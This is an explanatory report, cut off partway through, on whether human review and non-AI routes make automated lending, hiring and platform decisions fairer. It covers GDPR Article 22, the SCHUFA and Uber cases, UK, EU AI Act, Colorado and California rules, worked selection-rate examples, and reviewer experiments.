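# Human oversight and non-AI alternatives as fairness safeguards in automated commercial decisions

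## What are these safeguards, and what unfairness are they meant to prevent?

An automated commercial decision is a company's decision about a person that a model makes or strongly shapes. A model here is a formula that a computer has fitted to past records to predict something about new people, such as whether a borrower will repay or whether a candidate suits a vacancy. Lenders, employers, insurers, landlords and work platforms use models, which can quickly apply the same rule to large numbers of cases. But using a model can also lead a company to refuse one group far more often than another, or to refuse an individual because of a mistake that nobody at the company has looked for.

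Lawmakers and companies often propose two safeguards. Human oversight is any arrangement in which people check, correct, override or stop a model. A non-AI alternative is a way to apply for the same loan or job in which no model scores or ranks the applicant. The case for both is that a person may notice unfairness that the model produces, or avoid it when deciding alone.

Fairness has two senses in this debate. Group fairness concerns measurable differences between groups in outcomes or errors, such as a difference in the rates at which a lender approves men and women. Individual fairness, as the term is used here, concerns the treatment each applicant is owed, such as a reason for a refusal and a decision based on correct facts. A safeguard can improve one without affecting the other.

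### From application to outcome

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes automation as a sequence in which a company collects data, a model turns the data into a score, and a threshold turns the score into an outcome. For example, a lender that offers personal loans online has records of past loans, which include each borrower's income, debts, payment history and postcode, and whether the borrower repaid. Whether the borrower repaid is the label, the answer the model has to reproduce. Training adjusts the model until its predictions for past borrowers match their labels as closely as possible.

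A new applicant fills in the same fields, and the model returns a score, such as an estimated 88% chance of repayment. If the lender sets its threshold at 90%, the applicant is refused within seconds. The threshold is a business choice. Lowering it would bring in more borrowers and more defaults, and could change the balance of approvals between groups without any change to the model.

### Where a person can enter

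People can intervene in this chain at four points. During training, staff choose the records and the label, correct entries that look wrong, or grade the model's output to help train the next version. Before a decision takes effect, a loan officer can read the file alongside the score and accept or override the recommendation. After a refusal, the applicant can appeal and have a person reconsider the case. Finally, a loan officer can decide instead of the model, without seeing a score. A non-AI alternative gives the applicant access to this last arrangement.

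The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, uses a narrower definition in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), where oversight means that at least one person actively monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The EDPS concentrates on oversight during live operation because a person can then still stop an output before it harms anyone. It also counts systems built from fixed, hand-written rules as automated decision-making. A route without AI may therefore still be automated, for example if a lender's system refuses everyone below a set income and no person reviews the applications.

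One office can have several of these entry points. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where a model proposes 100 candidates for each vacancy. Recruiters may work through the proposals or skip them and search the CV database themselves. They skipped the proposals for 21,695 (37%) of the 58,765 vacancies between April 2023 and July 2025. People also shaped the model's training, which used replies from candidates whom recruiters had contacted about earlier jobs. An appeal fits this setting badly because a candidate whom no recruiter contacts receives no refusal to contest.

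Jobindex recruiters are humans in the loop, meaning that a person takes part in every decision. A human on the loop supervises many decisions and steps in when something looks wrong. At the lender, an officer who signs off each application is in the loop, while a risk manager who watches weekly approval rates and can suspend the model is on the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds a more distant position, over the loop, for people who set objectives and review overall performance. The book rates in-the-loop control as the strongest and slowest, and warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when people have too many decisions to review. Over-the-loop control can handle large numbers of decisions but detects harm to individuals late. The book suggests combining these forms of oversight according to the stakes, with individual approval for large sums or vulnerable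 people.

The positions also differ in what a person can see. An officer reviewing one file can spot a misread payslip that the risk manager will never see, but can't see the approval rate for a whole group, as the risk manager can. A lender that relies on individual review to prevent group disparities is asking officers to correct a pattern that does not appear in any single file.

A reviewer is a person who sees a model's output and may change it. Two tendencies affect how well reviewers do this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it even when it is better than one's own judgment. The European Data Protection Supervisor considers a process equivalent to an automated one if the reviewer accepts the output mainly because a machine produced it. EU data protection law similarly calls for a reviewer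 with the authority, information and time to change the result.

### Where the unfairness comes from

Past decisions are the most direct source. Suppose the lender trains its model on its officers' past decisions because it has more of those records than of completed loans. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses this case for US mortgages, where a model trained on historical approvals and denials learns both the lender's criteria and the racial bias in those decisions. Training on repayment avoids copying the officers' decisions directly, but the lender has repayment records only for applicants who were approved.

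Labels can mislead in different ways, which affects what a reviewer can repair. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) uses a hypothetical bank to distinguish historical bias from measurement bias. Under historical bias, the label is accurate but reflects an unjust past. For example, members of a group may default more often because discrimination has held down their wages. Under measurement bias, the label itself is wrong, as it would be if collections staff recorded a late payment as a default sooner for one group than for another. A careful officer might find evidence of a wrong label in the file, but would find no such error under historical bias because the label is accurate.

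In the bank example, growing measurement bias steadily lowered the model's accuracy. Most techniques for adjusting a finished model's output failed to meet any standard of group fairness. The two remedies that worked were enforcing equal approval rates and leaving the protected trait out of the data.

Leaving the trait out is a fragile remedy, because other fields, called proxies, can reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) calls removing the trait alone ineffective for this reason. It gives the examples of a first name on a CV, which indicates gender, and browsing history, which can do so through a combination of small clues. The conflict with the bank example may be explained by how much the remaining fields reveal, and lenders' data tends to reveal more as it grows. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026)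 cites work by Fuster and colleagues, who found that machine-learning credit scores were more accurate on average than traditional scores but showed wider racial disparities. The paper attributes part of the problem to the larger set of features, some of which may stand in for race.

Uneven data is the third source. If the lender has few records from a group, the model may predict poorly for its members. Ceccon and colleagues compared the effects of the three sources using seven datasets, including a German credit file in which 73% of applicants over 25 are labelled "good risk", against 58% of younger ones. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group's records from the training data, changed the group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones, and strengthened or weakened the proxies, while keeping the test data clean. Biased labels combined with proxies did far more harm than missing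 records, which mattered less than the fairness literature usually assumes. For the lender, this means gathering more records from an under-served group may achieve little if past staff labelled those records unfairly.

Human oversight can itself add to unfairness. When the lender retrains its model on decisions that reviewers have confirmed or changed, the reviewers' habits shape the labels the model learns from. This creates a feedback loop, in which past decisions by the model or by people become training data for the next version.

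### How to measure it

The simplest measure of group fairness is the selection-rate ratio, which divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by another's:

selection-rate ratio = (share of group B approved) ÷ (share of group A approved)

A value of 1 means parity, and a value below 0.8 is a common warning sign under the four-fifths rule. US hiring guidelines from 1978 state that federal agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC, 2024). A smaller gap can still count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on only a few applicants. Kaya and Bogers treat the four-fifths figure as a rule of thumb that may not suit Europe.

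Its official standing in the United States is weakening. The federal personnel office, OPM, has deleted references to the guidelines from its regulations, citing a Justice Department opinion of June 9, 2026 that they are unlawful. The EEOC also planned to rescind its interpretive guidelines, with a final rule projected for November 2026, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The employment statute behind the guidelines still allows claims over disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that appears neutral disadvantages a group.

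The four-fifths rule was written for hiring, while US lenders are covered by Regulation B, which has also changed. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* reports that the regulation dropped its disparate-impact test on July 21, 2026. The consumer group NCLC, which criticises the removal, points out that the test had been in the regulation since 1977. A low ratio is still a useful measurement, whatever its legal consequences.

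The ratio does not account for whether the applicants in each group are equally creditworthy. One refinement is to calculate it only among qualified people, a measure that Kaya and Bogers call conditional demographic parity. Another approach is to compare the wrongful rejection rate between groups, which is the share of people who would have repaid but whom the lender refused. This rate comes closer to what most people mean by an unfair refusal, but it is harder to obtain because the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid and has to estimate it.

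### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the lender. The model recommends approval for 60% of A and 42% of B. A loan officer then looks at every rejection and can reverse it.

| Situation | Approved in A | Approved in B | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 600 | 420 | 0.70 |
| Officers reverse 10% of rejections in both groups | 640 | 478 | 0.75 |
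| Officers reverse 15% of A's rejections and 5% of B's | 660 | 449 | 0.68 |

The ratio rises even if officers reverse the same share of rejections in both groups, because group B starts with 580 rejections and group A with 400, so more people in B benefit. The effect is modest. Officers would have to reverse about 23% of all rejections to reach 0.8, and at that rate the lender might question whether the model is useful.

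In the bottom row, a person has reviewed every rejection and group B has gained 29 loans, but the disparity is wider than before. This could happen without any officer intending it, for example if applicants from group A sent in more of the documents that officers find persuasive. Someone who checked the overrides one at a time would find only additional approvals, each perhaps well justified.

The effect of review also depends on which rejections the officers reverse. Suppose 700 applicants in A and 600 in B would repay, and the model approves 560 and 390 of them. The wrongful rejection rate is then 20% in A and 35% in B. The officers then reverse 10% of rejections in each group. If they choose at random, the rates fall only to 18% and 31.5%, and 63 of the 98 new loans go to people who will default. If they choose only people who will repay, the rates fall to about 14% and 25%. The selection-rate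 ratio is 0.75 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether the officers are reviewing skillfully or choosing at random.

### What else the safeguards are for

Human involvement in automated decisions was first required for a reason closer to dignity, not for group fairness. Rijo traces the European rule to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from basing a judgment of human behaviour solely on automated processing, so that people would not have to submit to an assessment of their conduct that no other person had made. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which also applies to companies, gives people subject to certain automated decisions the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the result. A loan applicant can use these rights without showing that the lender treats any group worse than another.

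Correcting errors is a separate purpose, and it can even worsen the group measure. A model might refuse an applicant from group A because her file contains a stranger's debt. An officer who finds the mistake and approves the loan gives her what she was owed, but also lowers the ratio very slightly. Conversely, a lender could bring the ratio to 1 by adjusting thresholds without anyone reading a file, and she would still have nobody to tell about the debt. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, describes oversight as a safeguard against inappropriate judgments that machines make about people, which fits her case.

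Rijo puts accountability first among the rule's purposes, meaning that a human should remain answerable for decisions that change lives. At the lender, someone must be able to explain a refusal and bear responsibility if it was wrong. The EDPS warns that a company can also use this arrangement to deflect responsibility for the system it chose to install, by pointing to the officer who clicked "confirm".

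## When does the law count a human as really involved?

A loan officer who clicks "confirm" on every recommendation takes part in each decision, but most laws on automated commercial decisions do not count that as real involvement. To count, a person must consider more than the model's output and be able to change the result. The laws differ on what a company must do when no such person is involved. EU data protection law forbids the decision unless an exception applies. The UK has permitted most such decisions since February 2026, provided that the company offers safeguards. Under a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027, employers will have to prove that a reviewer did more than read the score.

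### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when a company makes a decision about a person based solely on automated processing, and the decision affects that person legally or in a similarly significant way. Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. "Similarly significant" is vaguer, but Rijo quotes two examples from the regulation's preamble, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human intervention. Choosing which advertisement to show someone usually falls outside the article.

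The Article 29 Working Party, the joint body of EU data protection regulators until 2018, adopted guidelines in 2017 on when a decision is "solely" automated. Under these guidelines, a company can't avoid that label just by putting an employee at the end of the process. Human involvement has to be meaningful rather than token. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. If staff routinely apply a model's output without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated.

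The online lender's model refuses an applicant with an estimated 88% chance of repayment. The decision falls outside Article 22 if an officer reads the payslips and bank statements and can approve the loan based on them, but not if the officer sees only that figure and a "confirm" button. Many real arrangements fall between the two, such as when an officer can read the file but needs a manager's permission to depart from the score. The guidelines set no minimum rate of overrides, and a rate would be hard to interpret because officers who never override the model may be rubber-stamping its decisions or carefully checking an accurate model.

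A company may still make solely automated decisions when the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or on consent must offer human intervention and a chance to contest the decision. A company can use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

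A person can therefore become involved before or after the decision. If a reviewer takes a real part before the decision is made, Article 22 does not apply. Under the contract exception, the lender can instead refuse thousands of applicants by machine and provide a person only for those who ask. Article 22 does not require the lender to choose the earlier review. Applicants who receive that review lose the article's right to contest the result, but they keep their other data protection rights, such as access to their data and correction of errors.

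The Working Party also read the article as a prohibition, which binds a company even if nobody complains. Reading it instead as a right that individuals must invoke would protect far fewer people, because many applicants never learn that a model refused them.

### SCHUFA: when another company's score is the decision

Lenders often buy scores from credit agencies, which raises the question of who made the decision. In one case, a bank refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the bank a poor score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it cited trade secrecy and described its method only in outline. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

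The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that division of labour on December 7, 2023, in case C-634/21. It held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a gap in protection, because the bank would be answerable for the refusal without knowing how the score was calculated, and the agency that calculated it could deny having made a decision. The judgment also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle.

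Under the judgment, human involvement depends on how far the bank's decisions rely on the score, so an employee's signature alone does not prove it. If officers refuse 98 of every 100 applicants below the agency's cut-off, the score has practically decided those cases. If they refuse 60, they are evidently giving weight to something else. The Court set no figure, so banks and agencies have to judge for themselves when reliance becomes strong.

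The reasoning in SCHUFA could extend beyond credit. A software vendor that ranks CVs for employers is in much the same position as a credit agency, at least where employers interview only the top-ranked candidates. The vendor would then need one of the three exceptions for its own ranking, even if a recruiter at the employer formally chooses whom to invite.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

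The European Commission proposed changing the article on November 19, 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposed text would have presented solely automated decisions as allowed under certain conditions. EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights organisations, criticised this as a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

As a second change, the Commission wanted to establish that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Working Party had read "necessary" more narrowly, asking whether the company could use a less intrusive method. It accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need to sift them automatically, but a lender with a few hundred could hardly make the same argument.

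Member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, resisted the first change. In March, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the Council's draft appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. An explanatory note from April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirmed that the compromise preserved the prohibition with its limited exemptions. But the compromise kept the more permissive account of necessity in the preamble. The May version, in the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), likewise provides that the fact that a human could make a decision does not prevent a company from making it solely by automated means.

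That clarification could matter more to applicants than the wording of the prohibition. Nearly every loan involves a contract, and a person could assess nearly every application. If a person's ability to make the decision no longer counts against the necessity of automating it, an online lender could more easily rely on the contract exception for all its refusals. It would still have to offer human intervention afterwards, so people would handle appeals rather than initial decisions.

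None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on the package on October 21, 2026, but Parliament had not adopted one and faced more than 1,000 amendments (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German trade report, gives February 2027 as the expected date for Parliament's position. Until the two institutions agree on a text, companies have to follow the current Article 22.

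### Uber, Ola and the symbolic reviewer

The largest penalty under Article 22 began with a complaint on behalf of 171 French Uber drivers. The Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, filed it with the French data protection regulator, CNIL, in 2020 and expanded it in 2021. The complaint covered the information Uber gave drivers, its transfers of their data outside the EU, and its automated disconnection of their accounts. The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation, with CNIL's cooperation, because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

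The Dutch authority dealt with the complaint in stages. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists a €10 million fine in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers and a €290 million fine in July 2024 for the data transfers. The decision on automated disconnection followed in August 2026, with a fine of €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022.

During those years Uber's software monitored driving behaviour and customer ratings. It temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for suspected fraud, such as taking detours to inflate fares or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. According to the authority, low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent deactivation. CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. A suspended driver could earn nothing through the platform, which made the effect significant enough for Article 22.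 The authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions.

Uber disputes part of the account. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company says that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing the 126 people in Europe it deactivated for low ratings in 2021. In a statement quoted in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Uber fined nearly 1 billion by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions* (2026), Uber said that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that the company's current safeguards include human reviews and appeals.

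The figure of 126 covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It excludes the temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which are central to the case and which Uber does not deny automating. The authority has not published its own total, so the number of drivers affected is unclear. Uber's argument that suspensions were brief is relevant to how serious the effect was, but even a short suspension stops a driver's income from the platform.

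Later review does not answer the authority's main objection either. Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover of €44.5 billion, or 46% of the maximum fine. Uber has stopped the conduct but has appealed, and no court has given a final judgment, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, an October summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection regulators. PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital rights group that helped the French drivers, is preparing a class action for compensation.

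A decision is harder to classify when a company says its staff were involved than when no human was. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on such a case in April 2023, brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's signals, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had failed to show that the staff's role was much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also applied the rules on automated decisions, including to deductions from drivers' earnings.

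The 2023 rulings show that a company can employ reviewers and still lose because it cannot prove what they contributed. Any lender or employer whose records contain only the model's score and the reviewer's click faces the same problem. Recruiters may soon face similar questions, since European data protection regulators plan joint action on recruitment in 2027.

The Platform Work Directive, a newer EU law that member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, deals with account suspensions more directly. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account, with no exception for contracts or consent. Under this rule, the French drivers would not have needed to argue about the meaning of "solely".

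Both Uber decisions concern individual fairness. Neither required evidence that Uber deactivated one group of drivers more often than another. Customer ratings could produce such a disparity if some passengers give drivers lower ratings because of their accent or ethnicity, and reviewing each case separately would not reveal it.

### The UK: permission with safeguards

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 5, 2026, allow a company to make significant decisions automatically if it provides safeguards. The company must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British lender no longer needs to fit its refusals into the exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation or consent, and can usually rely on its ordinary business interests.

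The main remaining restriction concerns sensitive data. A life insurer that uses medical records to refuse cover automatically still needs explicit consent or another narrow justification. A lender that uses income and payment history does not, even if those fields act as proxies for ethnicity. The restriction depends on the kind of input data, so it gives little protection against group disparities that arise through proxies.

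Article 22A puts into statute a test that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics, such as reliability or creditworthiness. The model's actual influence therefore matters, much as it did in the SCHUFA judgment. Article 22D lets ministers specify through regulations what does or does not count as meaningful involvement.

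The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, published draft guidance on the new rules in March 2026. Under its earlier guidance on AI and data protection, reviewers must actively check the system's recommendation and have the authority and competence to go against it. They should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider the available input data and take additional factors into account. The ICO also warned that a supposedly human decision can become solely automated because of automation bias or because reviewers cannot interpret how the model works.

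The EU and the UK thus define a real reviewer similarly, but the consequences of failing the test differ. In the EU, a lender with token reviewers breaks the law unless it qualifies for an exception. UK law treats the same lender's decisions as automated and generally permits them, but the lender breaks the law if it fails to provide the required safeguards. A UK lender that wrongly believes its officers are meaningfully involved has quite likely failed to provide them, because it will not have told applicants that they can ask for human intervention.

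### The EU AI Act: a duty to make oversight possible

The GDPR and its British successor focus on an individual decision, while the EU AI Act regulates the system that produces it. The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include models that assess a person's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, select job applicants, or help decide promotion and dismissal. The credit category excludes fraud detection.

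Article 14 applies to providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems or put them on the market. They must design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for its customers to take.

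Those customers are deployers, the companies that use the system, and Article 26 sets out their duties. A bank that licenses a credit model must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. An employer must also inform workers before using a high-risk system on them.

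The division makes sense because the provider and the bank control different things. The provider can build a screen that explains a score and offers an override button, but the bank decides how many files each officer gets and often cannot change the screen. Article 26 does not explicitly mention time, but a reviewer with 30 seconds for each file would hardly have the necessary support.

The two articles require that an overseer be able to intervene, but not that the overseer examine every applicant. A trained risk manager on the loop might satisfy them, depending on the system and its risks, even if no officer reads individual refusals. A bank with this arrangement could then comply with the AI Act while still making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, and those decisions would need an exception under Article 22.

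Companies have more time to prepare than the original EU AI Act gave them. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new deadlines as December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit and recruitment, and August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. KIberblick reports that the postponement took legal effect in July 2026. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) criticises the change for weakening the act before its main safeguards fully apply.

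### Colorado: the score counts once a reviewer has seen it

In Europe a regulator or court typically has to work out afterwards how much a model influenced a decision, whereas Colorado starts with a presumption. The state's law on automated decision-making, SB 26-189, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general adopted detailed rules for it on November 19, 2026. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) explains what the rules mean for hiring.

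Under Rule 6.2, a score, rank, classification or recommendation about a person is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if the employer reviewed it before or while deciding. The employer can rebut this presumption with evidence that the person who decided independently analysed substantial information besides the model's output, and had reasonably sufficient time and the authority and expertise to do so. Evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps.

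In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and looks at each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score while deciding, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. If the manager instead hires the top name on a ranked list without considering anything else, the employer cannot rebut the presumption.

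This approach addresses the weakness that defeated Uber in Amsterdam. The employer knows how long its recruiters spent on each application and what they read, while a rejected candidate cannot find out. Putting the burden on the employer gives it a reason to record this information from the start. Staney expects many recruitment teams to struggle, because they bought ranking tools to save time and have tracked how fast their recruiters work but never how they decide.

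Once the law covers a tool, the employer must tell rejected candidates within 30 days what role the tool played, and answer any request for more information within 15 days. If a candidate asks for human review, the employer has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 days to complete the review, in which AI "may not assist". An employer with strong evidence of independent review can rebut the presumption and avoid these duties. As under Article 22, candidates then lose the later review because the employer already provided a real one.

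Employers might produce the evidence without improving their decisions. Since departures from the model's output help a rebuttal, a company might encourage a few overrides just to have them on record. It could also have managers write down their own judgment before they see the score, which would be more useful because a manager who has already assessed a candidate is less likely to simply adopt the score.

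It is unclear how strictly Colorado will apply any of this. According to Staney, the rules are adopted but not yet final, and a court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI suspends enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies get 60 days to correct a violation. The presumption determines only whether the law covers a tool, not whether an employer discriminated.

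### California: ability and independent evidence

California's privacy regulator has its own test, set out in regulations on automated decision-making technology that impose duties from January 1, 2027. The regulations apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid that classification, a company needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. A recruiter who can reject a ranking but does not know what it measures would not meet this test. The test resembles the European standard, with more emphasis on whether the reviewer understands the model.

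SB 947, a California measure on disciplining and dismissing employees, addresses the problem of employers acting on an automated system's output without investigating for themselves. SB 7, an earlier bill on the same problem, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If the system's output was the main basis for a decision, a human reviewer would also have had to gather and consider other relevant information. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 in October 2025.

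If a worker is accused of low productivity, such an investigation could mean checking whether a machine had broken down or the worker had been on approved leave. The software may have no record of either. A reviewer who only reread its report would confirm the accusation, even if they had the authority to reject it.

### Would compliance make outcomes fairer?

All of these laws require more than a person's presence, but they differ on when the person must act and what the person must be able to do.

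| Rule | When a person must be involved | What the person must be able to do | Duty to improve group outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Before the decision, or on request afterwards under the contract and consent exceptions | Weigh the relevant data and change the result | None |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | On request after a solely automated decision | Intervene and reconsider the decision | None |
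| AI Act Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use, not necessarily in each case | Override outputs and stop the system | None in these articles |
| Platform Work Directive | Before a platform restricts or closes an account | Take the decision | Conditional: the platform must act on a high risk of discrimination |
| Colorado's rules | On request after a covered tool influences a rejection | Review the case without help from AI | None in the review rules |

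The lender from the earlier worked example shows how little the group measure depends on these standards. Its officers reviewed every rejection but reversed more of them in group A, which lowered the selection-rate ratio from 0.70 to 0.68. If each officer had read the whole file, taken enough time and used real authority to change the result, the review would count as meaningful under Article 22, and the reversals would be the kind of evidence that Colorado's rules favour. The disparity would still be wider than if the lender had used the model alone. Conversely, a lender that equalised its approval rates by adjusting thresholds, without any human review, would breach Article 22 unless an exception applied.

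Two EU provisions come closer to regulating outcomes. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and to take appropriate measures against them. This could improve group fairness, but it sets no target for results. The Platform Work Directive goes further by requiring platforms to evaluate the effects of automated decisions on workers at least every two years, including their effects on equal treatment. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which may include changing the system or stopping its use.

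Discrimination law can also cover unequal outcomes, and it generally applies whether a person, a model or both made the decision. A company that meets the rules on human involvement therefore still needs to compare approval and override rates between groups. None of the evidence Staney lists for rebutting Colorado's presumption involves that comparison, so an employer could collect all of it for every hiring decision without discovering that its reviewers help one group more than another.

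## Do reviewers catch a model's unfair recommendations?

A reviewer can have the authority, information and time that the law requires and still fail to notice that a model is biased. Researchers have tested how often this happens by giving some people recommendations from a model known to be biased, and others a fairer model or none. In two large experiments that measured group fairness, the biased recommendations shifted people's choices towards the group the model favoured, though professionals in one experiment mostly ignored the model and members of the public in the other followed it closely.

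### Professionals who mostly ignored the model

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service, ran the experiment with professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. To create a pool of applicants whose performance they could measure, they first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany in February 2023. To represent a job, the recruits had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. To represent a loan, they received 100 points (worth €4.30), which an investment turned into 300, and decided how many to repay the lender. On average they solved 61 sums and repaid 108 points.

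The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used each applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. They gave men much better grades than women, and Germans somewhat better grades than Italians. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered their accuracy from about 91% to 85%.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in the two countries chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, HR staff for a job and bankers for a loan. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 used a fair model and 477 used a generic one. Those with a model saw its overall grade for each applicant and its grade for each characteristic. The researchers told them which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers also paid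 all the professionals according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed, which gave them a reason to follow good advice.

Even when the model rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They largely disregarded both the fair and the generic model, following each equally often.

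According to the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), professionals without a model did about as well as if they had chosen at random, and having a model did not improve their results. Bankers working without a model got back an average of 109 points per loan, while users of the generic model would have earned 120 if they had followed it. This probably overstates the models' advantage, because the researchers trained them on people from the same pool as the applicants.

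The recommendations still affected who was selected. Without a model, the professionals slightly favoured women. When choosing between a man and an otherwise similar woman, they chose the woman about 54% of the time, a selection-rate ratio of roughly 0.85 for men. This gap disappeared among professionals with a fair model and reversed among those with a generic model, putting women at a disadvantage. In the longer report, the reversal occurred among male professionals, and the effect was weaker among female professionals.

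People mostly ignored the advice, but the original preference for women was only about four percentage points, so even a small effect was enough to cancel or reverse it. A gap that small also varies by chance between groups of participants, which could explain part of the change.

The pattern was different for nationality. The generic model reduced Italian applicants' chances, but the fair model did not remove German professionals' bias against them. If a model does not use nationality, a reviewer who prefers compatriots can still act on that preference.

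What the professionals said did not reliably match what they did. Before choosing, 51% said they preferred male applicants, but as a group they went on to favour women. Those who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it. Despite the warning, users of the generic model and users of the fair model rated their models equally fair. A company may therefore learn little about its reviewers' reliance on a model, or about the model's fairness, by asking the reviewers.

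Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They tended to put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a model. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the profession, but their answers suggest that some reviewers might notice a bias and not correct it because they think the company wants the result.

The task was much simpler than real hiring or lending. The professionals knew six facts about each applicant, and the "interview score" came from a questionnaire on motivation and self-confidence. HR managers have no particular expertise in predicting who can add numbers quickly, and loan officers normally see a payment history. Professionals might rely on a model more, or less, in work they know well.

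### Online participants who followed the model

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found much closer agreement between people and the model. They obtained usable data from 528 US residents recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Each participant screened résumés in four scenarios for one of 16 occupations, ranging from usher to nurse practitioner. Every scenario included five male candidates. Two were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four were about equally qualified, while the fifth was unqualified and helped disguise the study's purpose.

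Participants had four minutes to choose three candidates to interview. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other, so the researchers could count how often white candidates formed the majority. Someone with no racial preference would choose a white majority about half the time.

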